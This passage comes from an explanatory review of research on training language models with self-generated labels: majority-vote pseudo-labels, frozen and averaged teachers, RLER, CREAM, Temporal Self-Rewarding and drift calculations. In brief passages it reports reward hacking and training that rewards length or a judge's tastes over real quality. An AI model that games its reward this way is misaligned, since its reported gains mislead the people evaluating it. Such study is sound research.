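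On DAPO-14k, the accuracy of pseudo-labels from the current model's vote rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The frozen teacher's labels stayed at about the same accuracy, around 25% for Qwen3-4B, while the averaged teacher's labels improved steadily. So lag kept the labels from getting worse, but they improved only when the teacher was also updated.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fixing the labeller, because the teacher is also the reference model in GRPO's penalty. Freezing it therefore also holds the student closer to its starting point. This effect was probably small, since the penalty's weight was only 0.001.

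A vote taken once before training is an even simpler fixed labeller, and Shafayat and colleagues found it stable. *RESTRAIN* (2025), which proposes another way to train without answers, warns that fixed votes reduce the risk of rewarding mere consistency but don't remove it. The labels can't drift, but they keep the starting model's confident mistakes for the whole run.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested a method that labels each question using the current model's vote on a reworded version. It remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, where the averaged teacher did not collapse. Rewording the question can expose inconsistent answers, but the same weights still answer both versions.

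Lag may lower accuracy when there is no collapse to prevent. In another test, the models trained without labels on the same 83 AMC competition problems used to test them. Earlier experiments had shown that training on so few problems rarely causes collapse. Qwen3-8B averaged 51.4% accuracy over 64 attempts with plain voting and 49.3% with the slower, averaged teacher. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.4% with plain voting and 41.6% with the averaged teacher.

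### Three measures of reward bias

The second experiment starts from a diagnosis of what goes wrong when a model rewards itself. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures, which they call reward noise, self-feedback bias and symmetry bias. For G outputs to one question, let r_i be the reward that output i receives and r*_i the reward it would get from a true answer key. The noise is the average size of the error:

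ρ_noise = (1/G) Σ |r_i − r*_i|

The second measure captures how closely the reward follows the opinion of the model that wrote the output. Let r̃_i be the reward that this model's own vote would give:

ρ_selfbias = 1 − (1/G) Σ |r_i − r̃_i|

If a single model labels its own outputs, r_i and r̃_i are identical and the value is 1. The value falls when other models change the reward.

The third measure concerns the direction of the errors. FP is the average amount by which rewards are too high, and FN is the average amount by which they are too low. If errors affected right and wrong outputs equally often, FN/FP would equal the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. With p_t as the share of right outputs, the measure is

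ρ_symbias = FN/FP − p_t/(1 − p_t)

Negative values mean that training rewards wrong answers too generously.

In the invented mix of problems used earlier, nine of 16 outputs are right on 70% of problems. On the other 30%, nine outputs share a wrong answer and only five are right. The vote makes no errors on the first group. On the second it wrongly rewards nine outputs and wrongly rejects five, so the noise is 14/16 there and 0.26 over the whole batch. The self-feedback bias over the batch is 1. FN/FP is 5/9, or 0.56, but because 49% of all outputs are right, unbiased errors would give 0.95. The symmetry bias is therefore −0.40. Most votes are right, but the errors fall on hard problems, where they mostly reward wrong outputs.

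### Varying the biases separately

The three measures change together in an ordinary run, so Tan and colleagues separated them by corrupting correct rewards in controlled ways. They used 375,000 generated arithmetic problems and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They flipped rewards at random to control the amount of noise, flipped them unevenly to control its direction, and used a third procedure to tie the rewards to the model's current predictions.

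More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying rewards to the model's predictions strengthened learning when the majority answer was right, but pushed the model further in the wrong direction when that answer was wrong.

They also corrected wrong rewards in an ordinary majority-vote run. Correcting a random 10% of the false rewards raised final accuracy from 57.6% to 66.6%, correcting 30% raised it to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every wrongly withheld reward raised it to only 74.8%. A majority-vote run may contain many more false rewards than wrongly withheld ones, so this doesn't prove that each false reward does more harm. The experiment with equal noise levels is better evidence for that.

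If false rewards are a bigger danger than missed ones, a checkpoint ensemble should discard questions on which agreement between checkpoints falls below a threshold. This will withhold some deserved rewards, but it should remove more of the undeserved ones.

### Two models that label for each other

Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER). Its standard version trains two copies of the same starting model, each on half of the questions, so the copies diverge. They train at the same time, and neither is an earlier checkpoint of the other.

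On each question, both models write eight outputs. RLER pools the 16 and takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label. It then blends two rewards:

r = (1 − a)s + ah

Here h is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, and s is the share of the pool with the same answer as the output. The confidence in the majority answer, a, combines how often that answer appears in the pool with the probabilities that the models assigned to its tokens.

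Suppose the pool contains nine copies of a wrong answer, five copies of the right answer and two different stray answers, and that a is 0.56. The wrong answer gets about 0.81, the right answer 0.14 and each stray answer 0.03. The wrong answer still scores highest, but the right answer now scores above the stray ones. A plain vote would give both the right answer and the stray ones 0.

RLER then chooses which outputs to train on, keeping fewer copies of the majority answer when confidence is low and most of the minority answers. In this example it would keep four or five of the nine wrong outputs and all seven others. After training, RLER merges the weights of both models into a single model.

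Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 DAPO problems and tested it on six sets of competition problems. Every method could generate 16 outputs per question.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy of one attempt | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model grades its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| One model's majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
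| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER finished 1.4 points below training on true answers and 4.5 points above training on a single model's vote. It also made training steadier. Among checkpoints near the best one, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the single model's vote. RLER's accuracy kept rising as the training set grew from 8,000 to 1,024,000 problems.

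When the model graded its own answers, accuracy fell to about half its starting level. All the successful label-free methods in the table compare final answers or measure confidence instead of grading. A checkpoint ensemble that reads and grades mathematical solutions may therefore do much worse than one that solves the problems and votes.

### How much did the second model add?

RLER combines an ensemble with a new blended reward and a selection rule, so its total gain doesn't measure the value of a second model. On the competition problems, a single model using only the blended reward reached 36.0%, which accounts for three of the 4.5 points by which RLER beat a plain vote. The second model, the selection rule and the final merge together added the other 1.5 points.

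The ensemble contributed more on the arithmetic problems. A single model's vote gave 57.4%, and an ordinary vote shared by several models gave 67.6%. Blending the rewards without an ensemble gave 63.2%, and the full method, with four models, gave 71.5%.

The two copies also diverged surprisingly fast. At the start of the competition run, the pooled vote was 0.5 points more accurate than the average member's vote. The lead grew to 3.7 points after a fifth of training and 4.9 after two-fifths, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Models with identical starting weights can therefore come to make different enough mistakes within one run that pooling their votes improves accuracy. The later decline may mean that learning from shared rewards made their mistakes more alike again.

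Adding more models hardly improved accuracy. With 16 outputs per question in total, the average was 37.5% for two models, 37.6% for four and 37.2% for eight. Memory use rose roughly in proportion to the number of models. The eight-model ensemble had the biggest gap between its pooled vote and its average member, but each model's vote was noisier because it was based on only two outputs.

### The objection to lagged copies

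Tan and colleagues group methods that use a model's "lagged reference versions" with those in which the current model labels its own outputs. In their view, both often tie the reward to the model's own confidence and so strengthen its confident mistakes. An earlier checkpoint's labels differ from the current model's only while training has moved the current model away from that checkpoint.

The averaged teacher in Co-rewarding-II can pick up the student's mistakes. If the student becomes and remains confident in a wrong answer, its later weights gradually enter the average, and the teacher comes to give the same answer. Freezing the teacher prevents this, but the student is still rewarded for learning mistakes the teacher already makes.

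The evidence for the objection is incomplete. The detailed analysis of self-feedback bias covers votes by the current model and self-grading, not averaged teachers. RLER beat Co-rewarding by 2.2 points, but its reward formula may explain that, since a single model with the same formula also beat Co-rewarding. The results table also omits which version of Co-rewarding was used, so the 35.3% may not come from an averaged teacher. In the runs by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the averaged teacher's labels kept getting more accurate, so what it learned outweighed any mistakes it inherited, at least over about 300 updates.

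The difference between the methods nearly disappeared on general-knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a broad collection of questions and tested on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. Its accuracy was 54.1% with one model's vote, 54.8% with Co-rewarding and 55.1% with RLER. Training with the true answers gave 56.4%.

### When the older model is out of date

An old checkpoint can also fail because it is less capable. In *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a later version of a model teach an earlier one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They trained Qwen3 models for 50 updates, saved the result as a "future" teacher, and restarted the student from its original weights.

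In the version without an answer key, the restarted student generates eight outputs for each problem. If more than half agree on an answer, training uses that answer, with the original model as the teacher. If not, but more than half of the future model's outputs agree, the future model supplies both the answer and the token probabilities that the student learns from. When neither model has a majority, training uses the student's most common answer.

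Average accuracy on three competition sets rose from 26.8% to 30.0% for the 4-billion-weight model and from 48.7% to 57.4% for the 8-billion-weight model, compared with training that used only the original model as teacher. On the problems where the future model's vote replaced the student's, the future vote was right more often:

| Model | Problems | Restarted student's vote right | Future model's vote right |
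|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 65.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75 | 66.7% | 73.3% |

These differences are only four and five problems. The selection also favours the future model, because the procedure picks problems on which that model had a clear majority and the student did not. A fair test of staleness would compare both models' votes on every problem. Still, like the frozen teacher's flat label accuracy, the results suggest that a model trained for longer can correct some answers on which its earlier version is unsure.

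*Train Ahead, Distill Back* also compares ordinary teachers when true answers are available. Average accuracy was 27.5% with the frozen first checkpoint as teacher, 25.8% with an averaged teacher and 25.1% with the current model. The frozen teacher's slight advantage over the averaged one is the opposite of the result in *Co-rewarding*. The results may differ because the answer key decided which outputs were correct, so the teacher only had to supply token probabilities. Updating the teacher as the model improves may matter most when the teacher also has to supply the answer.

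With the same answer key, a future teacher raised the average to 41.3% when it took part during the first 25 updates. The average was 30.2% when it took part during updates 25 to 50 instead, and 28.0% during updates 50 to 75, so the more advanced labeller helped most when the student was furthest behind it.

A checkpoint ensemble has the opposite problem, because its members fall further behind the model being trained as training continues. If the original model always keeps a vote, its votes on the hardest problems may increasingly be guesses.

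### Learning the answer format

As with the confidence rewards described earlier, some of the gains in these studies probably come from learning how to present an answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 72.4% on the competition problems in MATH500 but only 27.8% on the much easier school problems in GSM8K. The program that marked GSM8K probably could not find the final answer in many of the model's outputs, since a model that can do the harder mathematics is unlikely to find school problems so difficult. Every reward tested on DAPO-14k raised the GSM8K score to at least 77%.

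In the best-known result from *Co-rewarding*, Qwen3-8B reached 94.0% on GSM8K with the averaged teacher and 87.2% with true answers. However, true answers did better on the other three mathematics tests. The averaged teacher recovered 89% of the improvement that true answers gave Qwen3-8B when GSM8K was included, and 72% when it was excluded.

Format can also explain part of the damage in a collapse. In one example, a model trained by plain voting correctly worked out a total of 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. When Qwen3-4B collapsed in this way, it mainly stopped giving useful final answers to mathematics problems. Its score for predicting the output of code fell only from 53.0% to 52.8%.

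Comparisons between trained models are less affected, because all of them had a chance to learn the format. The averaged teacher's lead over the frozen one on AMC and MATH500 is therefore better evidence than any model's improvement over its starting score.

### Rewards that contain no information

Qwen models have sometimes improved even when their rewards were random. Wilson and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both cite work on these spurious rewards by Shao and colleagues (2025), and both warn that the pretraining data may have included test problems. If random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has, a higher score doesn't show that the pseudo-labels taught it anything.

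The choice of model also affects whether training stays stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several models for a long time with majority voting and with self-certainty. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialised mathematics model, remained stable with majority voting, and even it collapsed after about 200 updates with self-certainty. A Llama model got worse on MATH while its training rewards rose. RLER's main result comes from the 7-billion-weight model in the same Qwen2.5-Math series, so it may not be typical of other models.

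The model can't have memorised the generated arithmetic problems, so they serve as a control. When Tan and colleagues gave the small Qwen model random rewards on these problems, its accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Voting and RLER improved it, so their rewards must have carried real information. The table shows how much of the improvement from true answers each method recovered. The arithmetic results for RLER use four models.

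| Training problems and model | Start | One model's vote | RLER | True answers | Share recovered by the vote | Share recovered by RLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7% | 33.0% | 37.5% | 38.9% | 55% | 89% |
| BigMath, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 14.1% | 16.2% | 17.3% | 14% | 70% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 48.4% | 63.9% | 70.2% | 45% | 84% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.5% | 57.4% | 71.5% | 93.2% | 31% | 58% |

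RLER beat the single-model vote in every row, including both Llama models, so its advantage isn't specific to Qwen. But the small gap between RLER and true answers in the main experiment is not typical. On arithmetic with the small Qwen model, the gap was almost 22 points.

### Fewer problems solved in eight attempts

Average accuracy can rise while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 54.8% of the competition problems at least once in eight attempts. After training with RLER, it solved 52.8% by the same measure, although a single attempt was right much more often. Training on labels from one model's vote instead lowered the share to 47.1%, and training on true answers raised it slightly, to 55.5%.

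The loss was greater on arithmetic. Before training, the small Qwen model solved 89.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. That fell to 75.8% after RLER and 60.2% after training on its own votes, so the ensemble prevented about half of the loss caused by voting alone. These losses fit the earlier account of self-training as sharpening.

A lost answer matters more if the loop continues, because no labeller can reward an answer the model never produces. Stored checkpoints could help where RLER's two current models can't, because an older version may still be able to produce the answer.

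### Votes of stored checkpoints

The answer-voting experiment by Li and colleagues supports that possibility. Spreading 64 attempts per problem over eight checkpoints, instead of taking them all from the last one, raised the chance that at least one was right by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, by 13 on AMC and by 4 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, five attempts spread over the checkpoints matched 64 from the last one.

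The checkpoints' majority vote was also more accurate than the last checkpoint's, so it would probably start out as a better source of pseudo-labels. It is uncertain how much of that advantage would remain in a training loop. The experiment used 64 attempts per problem, while the averaged teacher in Co-rewarding-II used eight. The checkpoints also came from training guided by true answers. In a loop without those answers, an early mistake could spread to every later checkpoint, and the checkpoints' disagreements might be less useful.

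*GTR-Turbo* (2025) uses stored checkpoints while training a vision-language model to act in a simulated environment. After each round, it stores the new checkpoint and merges the weights of all the stored checkpoints into one teacher. At every step, the teacher writes out reasoning about the situation, and the model learns to imitate that reasoning. But the reward comes from the environment, so an outside signal still determines which actions succeed.

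Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model trains on a vote of its own stored checkpoints. Li and colleagues come closest to proposing one. Their suggestions for future work include finding a way to transfer the gains from sampling many checkpoints to one attempt by one model.

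## Does it work where outputs can only be judged better or worse?

An earlier checkpoint has to rank or grade the newest model's outputs when they are essays, images or replies to instructions. *CREAM* is the most detailed test of this on language models, and it compares the current model's ranking of its own outputs with its predecessor's ranking of the same outputs.

### A second ranking from the previous checkpoint

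In each round, the current model writes five outputs per prompt. Both checkpoints score every output by a log ratio, log M(y|x) − log M_0(y|x), where M_0 is the starting model. Kendall's tau, written τ, then measures how well the two rankings agree. To calculate it, take every possible pair of outputs, count the pairs that both checkpoints put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. The result runs from −1 to 1. Here is an invented case with four outputs:

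| Output | Rank from the current model | Rank from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

The checkpoints rank A and B in different orders, and also A and C, but rank the other four pairs in the same order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. *CREAM* converts this into a consistency rate, (τ + 1)/2, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order, here 0.67.

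The preference pair comes from the current model's ranking alone, so A becomes the preferred output and D the rejected one. The previous checkpoint only affects how firmly training applies that label. If c is the consistency rate and L is the DPO loss, the training loss is

c × L(A over D) + (1 − c) × L(D over A)

In the DPO formula given earlier, a and b are the log ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs. The softened loss is lowest when β(a − b) equals ln[c/(1 − c)], or 0.69 in this example. With an ordinary label, c is 1 and widening the gap always lowers the loss. At the start of training, the softened label produces a gradient one third as large as the ordinary label does.

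The label is softened even though both checkpoints rank A above D. *CREAM* also averages c over all the prompts in a round and applies that one value to every pair. The average measures how far to trust the batch of labels as a whole, but doesn't identify the doubtful ones.

If c falls below 0.5, the best gap becomes negative, and training pushes the model towards the output it ranked last. This may have happened in the first self-labelled round, for which Wang and colleagues report an average c of 0.39, although another of their tables gives 0.73 for the same two checkpoints. In that round, the previous checkpoint is also M_0 itself, whose log ratio is zero for every output, so the program has to rank outputs by M_0's plain probabilities instead.

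### What the second ranking changed

Wang and colleagues first tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples, then ran two rounds of training on self-labelled outputs. Most of the 21,000 prompts came from the training sets of five tests: one on school mathematics, two on science, one on elementary facts and one on social situations. The training labels were preferences, but the tests have right answers, so the scores below, averaged over the five tests, don't depend on a judge's taste.

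| Model | Labels | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Current model alone | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3 | *CREAM* | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Current model alone | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | *CREAM* | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Current model alone | 55.4% | 54.9% | 49.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | *CREAM* | 55.4% | 56.1% | 57.5% |

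For the two Llama 2 models, and for Llama 3 in a longer run, the main benefit was avoiding damage from self-training. With the current model's labels alone, Llama 3's accuracy had fallen to 68.6% after five self-labelled rounds. With *CREAM*, it peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still 82.7% after five.

Several variants of the Llama 3 run help to show where the gain came from.

| Change to the ordinary loop | Accuracy after two rounds |
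|---|---|
| None | 80.7% |
| Lowest score from three models trained side by side | 81.0% |
| Mean score from three models trained side by side | 81.3% |
| DPO loss at a quarter of its usual weight | 81.3% |
| Fixed consistency rate, chosen by search | 81.3% |
| Separate consistency rate for each prompt | 82.2% |
| *CREAM* | 83.4% |

The three models trained side by side differed only in learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Averaging their scores, the variant closest to a checkpoint ensemble, added just 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues also considered pooling all the stored checkpoints, but argued that storage and computation would grow with every round, and did not test it.

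Using a separate consistency rate for each prompt did worse than using the average across prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, since five outputs provide only ten pairs to compare. The agreement filter in the earlier pseudocode may have the same problem, because it uses only a few grades for one prompt to decide whether to keep a label. The previous checkpoint's ranking seems to be more useful for judging the round as a whole than for judging individual prompts.

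Replacing the previous checkpoint with an external reward model, while the current model still chose the pairs, made almost no difference to Llama 3's accuracy after one round (81.6% against 81.7%). For the weaker Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy from 48.8% to 50.2%. An old checkpoint may therefore be good enough as a second judge only when the model could already judge outputs fairly well.

The scoring method also mattered. When Llama 3 wrote grades instead of comparing probabilities, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2% over two rounds. With *CREAM* added to the written grades, accuracy was 80.6%, about where it began. A group of small checkpoints that write verdicts would probably have the same problem.

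### High agreement, moderate accuracy

*CREAM* also gives a rough idea of how strongly successive checkpoints' judging errors are correlated. After two rounds, the last two checkpoints put 92% of pairs in the same order, but the models ordered at most about 70% of test pairs correctly. If each checkpoint gets 30% of pairs wrong and they disagree on 8%, both are wrong on 26%, compared with 9% if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation is therefore (0.26 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.81. Three checkpoints with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones.

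The estimate is crude because the agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of outputs. The correlation also depends on how the model is trained. In the ordinary loop, the last two checkpoints agreed on only 46% of pairs, slightly less than two random orderings would. Pooling such unstable rankings could remove a lot of noise, but little real judgement might remain. *CREAM*'s softer labels probably change the model less in each round, so agreement may have risen partly just because neighbouring checkpoints became more alike.

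### Blending the scores of three checkpoints

Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024), in *SeRA*, combined several checkpoints' probabilities into the score itself. Like the loop by Chen and colleagues, theirs scores an output by how much the last round of training raised its probability. In the third round, it blends that score with the one from the round before:

s = 0.7[log M_2 − log M_1] + 0.3[log M_1 − log M_0]

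Multiplying this out gives 0.7 log M_2 − 0.4 log M_1 − 0.3 log M_0. As with the simpler log ratio, an output scores lower when an older checkpoint assigns it a higher probability, so the blend smooths the direction of training over two rounds rather than combining the checkpoints' ratings of quality.

The loop ran for three rounds, and the blend could not begin until the third. The first round used only existing labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. From the second round on, the program kept the 70% of existing pairs with the widest score gaps and added pairs made from the current model's outputs. Claude 3 then compared the trained models with their starting versions on AlpacaEval prompts.

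| Model | Repeated DPO on existing pairs | *SeRA*, same number of pairs | *SeRA*, more self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 64.5% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 63.2% | 70.7% | 77.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 89.0% | 86.9% | 92.7% |

These win rates measure the whole method, including its filter for existing pairs. The only direct evidence on the blend comes from TinyLlama, where weights of 0.1 to 0.5 on the older score worked better than 0.7 to 0.9. At moderate weights, the blend hardly changed which pairs the program selected, so it could prevent only a few mistakes. Ko and colleagues report similarities of 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 means identical selections.

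### When the two outputs become too alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the preference pairs in an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected outputs shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two outputs also became more similar.

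Some of this narrowing is a sign of success. As the model improves, its worst outputs improve as well, and seven attempts at a prompt may all be decent. But the loop then has less to learn from. The DPO update for one pair is proportional to

(1 − σ(r)) × [∇ log M(chosen) − ∇ log M(rejected)]

where r is the scaled gap β(a − b) and each ∇ term is the change in weights that would raise the probability of that output fastest. If the outputs are near-paraphrases, the two terms are almost equal and cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between them is at most a constant times the distance between the outputs' internal representations. The constant varies from pair to pair, so the proof does not give the speed at which learning stops.

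A narrow quality gap between outputs also makes labels less reliable. Suppose two outputs differ in quality by 0.9 points and each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The better output gets the higher grade about 90% of the time. If the difference shrinks to 0.1, that falls to 56%, and nearly half the labels are wrong. Averaging grades from several checkpoints would reduce the noise but could not widen the gap.

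### Rejected outputs from the first model

Temporal Self-Rewarding addresses the problem by taking the two outputs in each pair from different points in training. Let M_0 be the model after its initial tuning and M_t the current one. Each round has two phases.

1. M_t and M_0 each write seven outputs per prompt, and M_t grades all fourteen. The best output from M_t becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-graded of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
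2. DPO on these pairs turns M_t into a temporary "future" model.
3. The future model writes seven more outputs, which M_t also grades. If the best of these beats the chosen output, it takes its place. The rejected output stays the same.
4. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from M_t, produces M_(t+1).

For example, if M_t's own outputs have grades from 3 to 4, an ordinary pair would match an output graded 4 with one graded 3. If M_0's worst output has a grade of 1 and the future model's best has a grade of 5, the pair matches those two outputs instead.

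The earlier model supplies outputs, but the current model does all the labelling, so the results can't show whether old checkpoints are good judges. In its account of Meta-Rewarding, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* says that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and makes reward hacking more likely, which is a reason to keep the judge current. But nobody ran a comparison in which M_0 or a group of checkpoints graded the same outputs.

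Each round of the new method trains two models, so the table below compares two rounds of it with four rounds of the ordinary method. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last two columns give length-corrected win rates.

| Model | Ordinary | Temporal | Ordinary, corrected | Temporal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
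| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.69% | 29.44% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 35.9% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 35.2% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The gains are large for the three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Correcting for length removes the smallest model's gain. The largest model gains 0.75 points before the correction, or six of the test's 805 prompts, and about three points after it.

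Most of the improvement came from the old outputs. When Wang and colleagues left out the future model and ran four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate was 29.06%, 0.4 points below the full method with the same number of training runs. Adding the future model raised the length-corrected win rate more, from 25.7% to 27.9%.

When rejected outputs all come from one fixed model, training can widen the gap between new and old outputs by learning any feature that separates them, whether or not it makes the new ones better. Length is an obvious candidate. The average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from 1,324 before the loop to 1,882 with the ordinary method and 2,063 with the new one.

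An experiment by Wang and colleagues adds to this suspicion. They replaced the model's own grades with those of AutoJ, a separate judge model that comes in two sizes.

| Grades from | Ordinary, last round | Temporal, last round | Ordinary, corrected | Temporal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | 19.7% | 29.4% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| AutoJ, 6 billion weights | 22.4% | 28.6% | 21.0% | 22.3% |
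| AutoJ, 13 billion weights | 28.9% | 35.4% | 19.6% | 19.9% |

The new method kept its lead in raw win rate with every judge, but after correction for length, the lead almost disappeared with either version of AutoJ. With the larger version, the second round raised the raw rate from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-corrected rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Training pairs with a wider gap between the two outputs provide a stronger training signal, but they also reinforce whatever the judge overrates more strongly.

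### Averaging and voting in an image loop

In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two main ways of combining checkpoints, using image generators. They trained a reward model to tell 500 high-quality target images from a generator's ordinary outputs. Images scored higher the more they resembled the target set. The generator made ten images per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images formed a preference pair for DPO.

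To make the reward model more reliable, the team tried averaging several checkpoints saved during its training and having those checkpoints vote. They also tried retraining it on extra images that it had scored itself. They tested each version by using it to select images, without training the generator.

| Reward model | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 14.48 | 0.048 | 19.612 |
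| Average of checkpoints | 14.56 | 0.067 | 19.624 |
| Vote of checkpoints | 14.61 | 0.063 | 19.618 |
| Retrained with self-scored images | 14.18 | 0.071 | 19.651 |

FID measures the statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of reference images. ImageReward and PickScore are models that predict human preferences. Averaging and voting slightly improved both preference scores and slightly worsened FID. The differences are so small that repeated runs could easily reverse them, and retraining on more data did better than either method. The checkpoints came from a single training run of a separate reward model, so the generator's own earlier versions did not judge any outputs.

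Liu and colleagues then trained the generators for three rounds. In each round, they retrained the reward model to distinguish the same 500 target images from the generator's latest outputs, so the target images served as a fixed reference. The figures are FID scores, which aren't comparable with those in the table above.

| Generator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.06 | 66.20 | 64.98 | 63.61 |
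| Stable Diffusion XL | 62.83 | 62.36 | 62.13 | 61.95 |

For the older generator, 69% of the total improvement came in the first round. The newer one improved by less than one point over all three rounds. The target images and the FID reference images both came from JourneyDB, a collection of AI-generated pictures, so a lower FID partly means the outputs look more like that collection.

Fourteen volunteers also compared images for 50 prompts and preferred the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original 74.4% of the time. This supports the claim that the loop improved the images, but the volunteers did not compare images chosen by one checkpoint with images chosen by several.

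### Judges with similar tastes

On open-ended text, language models gave nearly all the final scores. Language models tend to favour writing like their own, and the judge's preferences can also influence the model before the loop starts. Temporal Self-Rewarding used GPT-4o to score answers for its grading examples, and kept only the sets that GPT-4o ranked in the same order as the original ratings. GPT-4o then judged the finished models, so a model that had learned GPT-4o's preferences from the grading examples would do well even if people saw no improvement.

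Tests with right answers avoid this problem, and they show smaller gains. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final scores were:

| Test | Start | Ordinary self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 53.0% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 53.1% | 53.8% | 54.9% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 50.5% | 51.8% | 54.4% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 22.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |

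The new method leads on all four tests, so the judge's preferences probably don't explain its whole advantage. But its lead on code is four problems out of 164, and none of these tests measures how well a model writes. The conference version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* also reports benefits from extending the method to online reinforcement learning on mathematics, where answers can again be checked.

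Most of these results come from models with 13 billion weights or fewer, after two or three rounds. Larger models may judge better and so gain less from a second opinion or a wider pair, as the small uncorrected gain at 70 billion weights suggests. Yuan and colleagues, who also worked at that size, expected the gains from self-rewarding to level off in realistic use. In a more direct test, people would compare essays from a loop labelled by several old checkpoints with essays from a loop labelled by the newest model alone, without knowing which were which. None of these studies did this.

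## Does the ensemble stop drift over many rounds, or only slow it?

Most of the loops above ran for two or three rounds, too few to show whether an error too small to notice in one round becomes serious after twenty, or whether including old checkpoints in the labeller would prevent this. A simple calculation gives a first answer, and mathematicians have proved results that test parts of it.

### How a constant bias adds up

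This calculation is an illustration with invented assumptions. Let b_t be the average bias of M_t as a judge, such as the number of points by which it overrates long answers. Suppose each new model copies its labeller's average bias in full and adds a fixed error d:

b_(t+1) = labeller's bias + d

If M_t labels alone, the labeller's bias is b_t, so the bias grows by d every round without limit.

If the last K checkpoints label with equal weight, they are on average (K − 1)/2 rounds older than M_t. Suppose the bias settles into growing by v per round. The labeller's bias is then b_t − v(K − 1)/2, and the new model's bias is b_t + v. Substituting both gives v = d − v(K − 1)/2, so

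v = 2d/(K + 1)

Three checkpoints halve the drift, and nine reduce it to a fifth.

Suppose an averaged teacher's weights each round are *a* times its old weights plus (1 − *a*) times the new model's, and that its bias averages in the same way. The new model's bias is always *d* above the teacher's, so the teacher's bias drifts up by (1 − *a*)*d* per round.

If all past versions count equally, each new one has a smaller share of the vote. Starting from zero, the bias after t rounds is

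d(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of t. It slows down continually but has no upper limit.

If an anchor with no bias gets a fixed share w of the weight and M_t gets the rest, the rule becomes b_(t+1) = (1 − w)b_t + d, and the bias levels off at d/w. If the remaining weight goes to older checkpoints instead, the bias takes longer to approach this limit, but the limit is no lower.

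The table shows the bias in units of d, starting from zero.

| Labeller | After 3 rounds | After 10 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | Grows by d per round |
| Last three checkpoints | 1.8 | 5.4 | 50.4 | Grows by d/2 per round |
| Averaged teacher, a = 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 10.9 | Grows by d/10 per round |
| All past versions equally | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 | Grows logarithmically |
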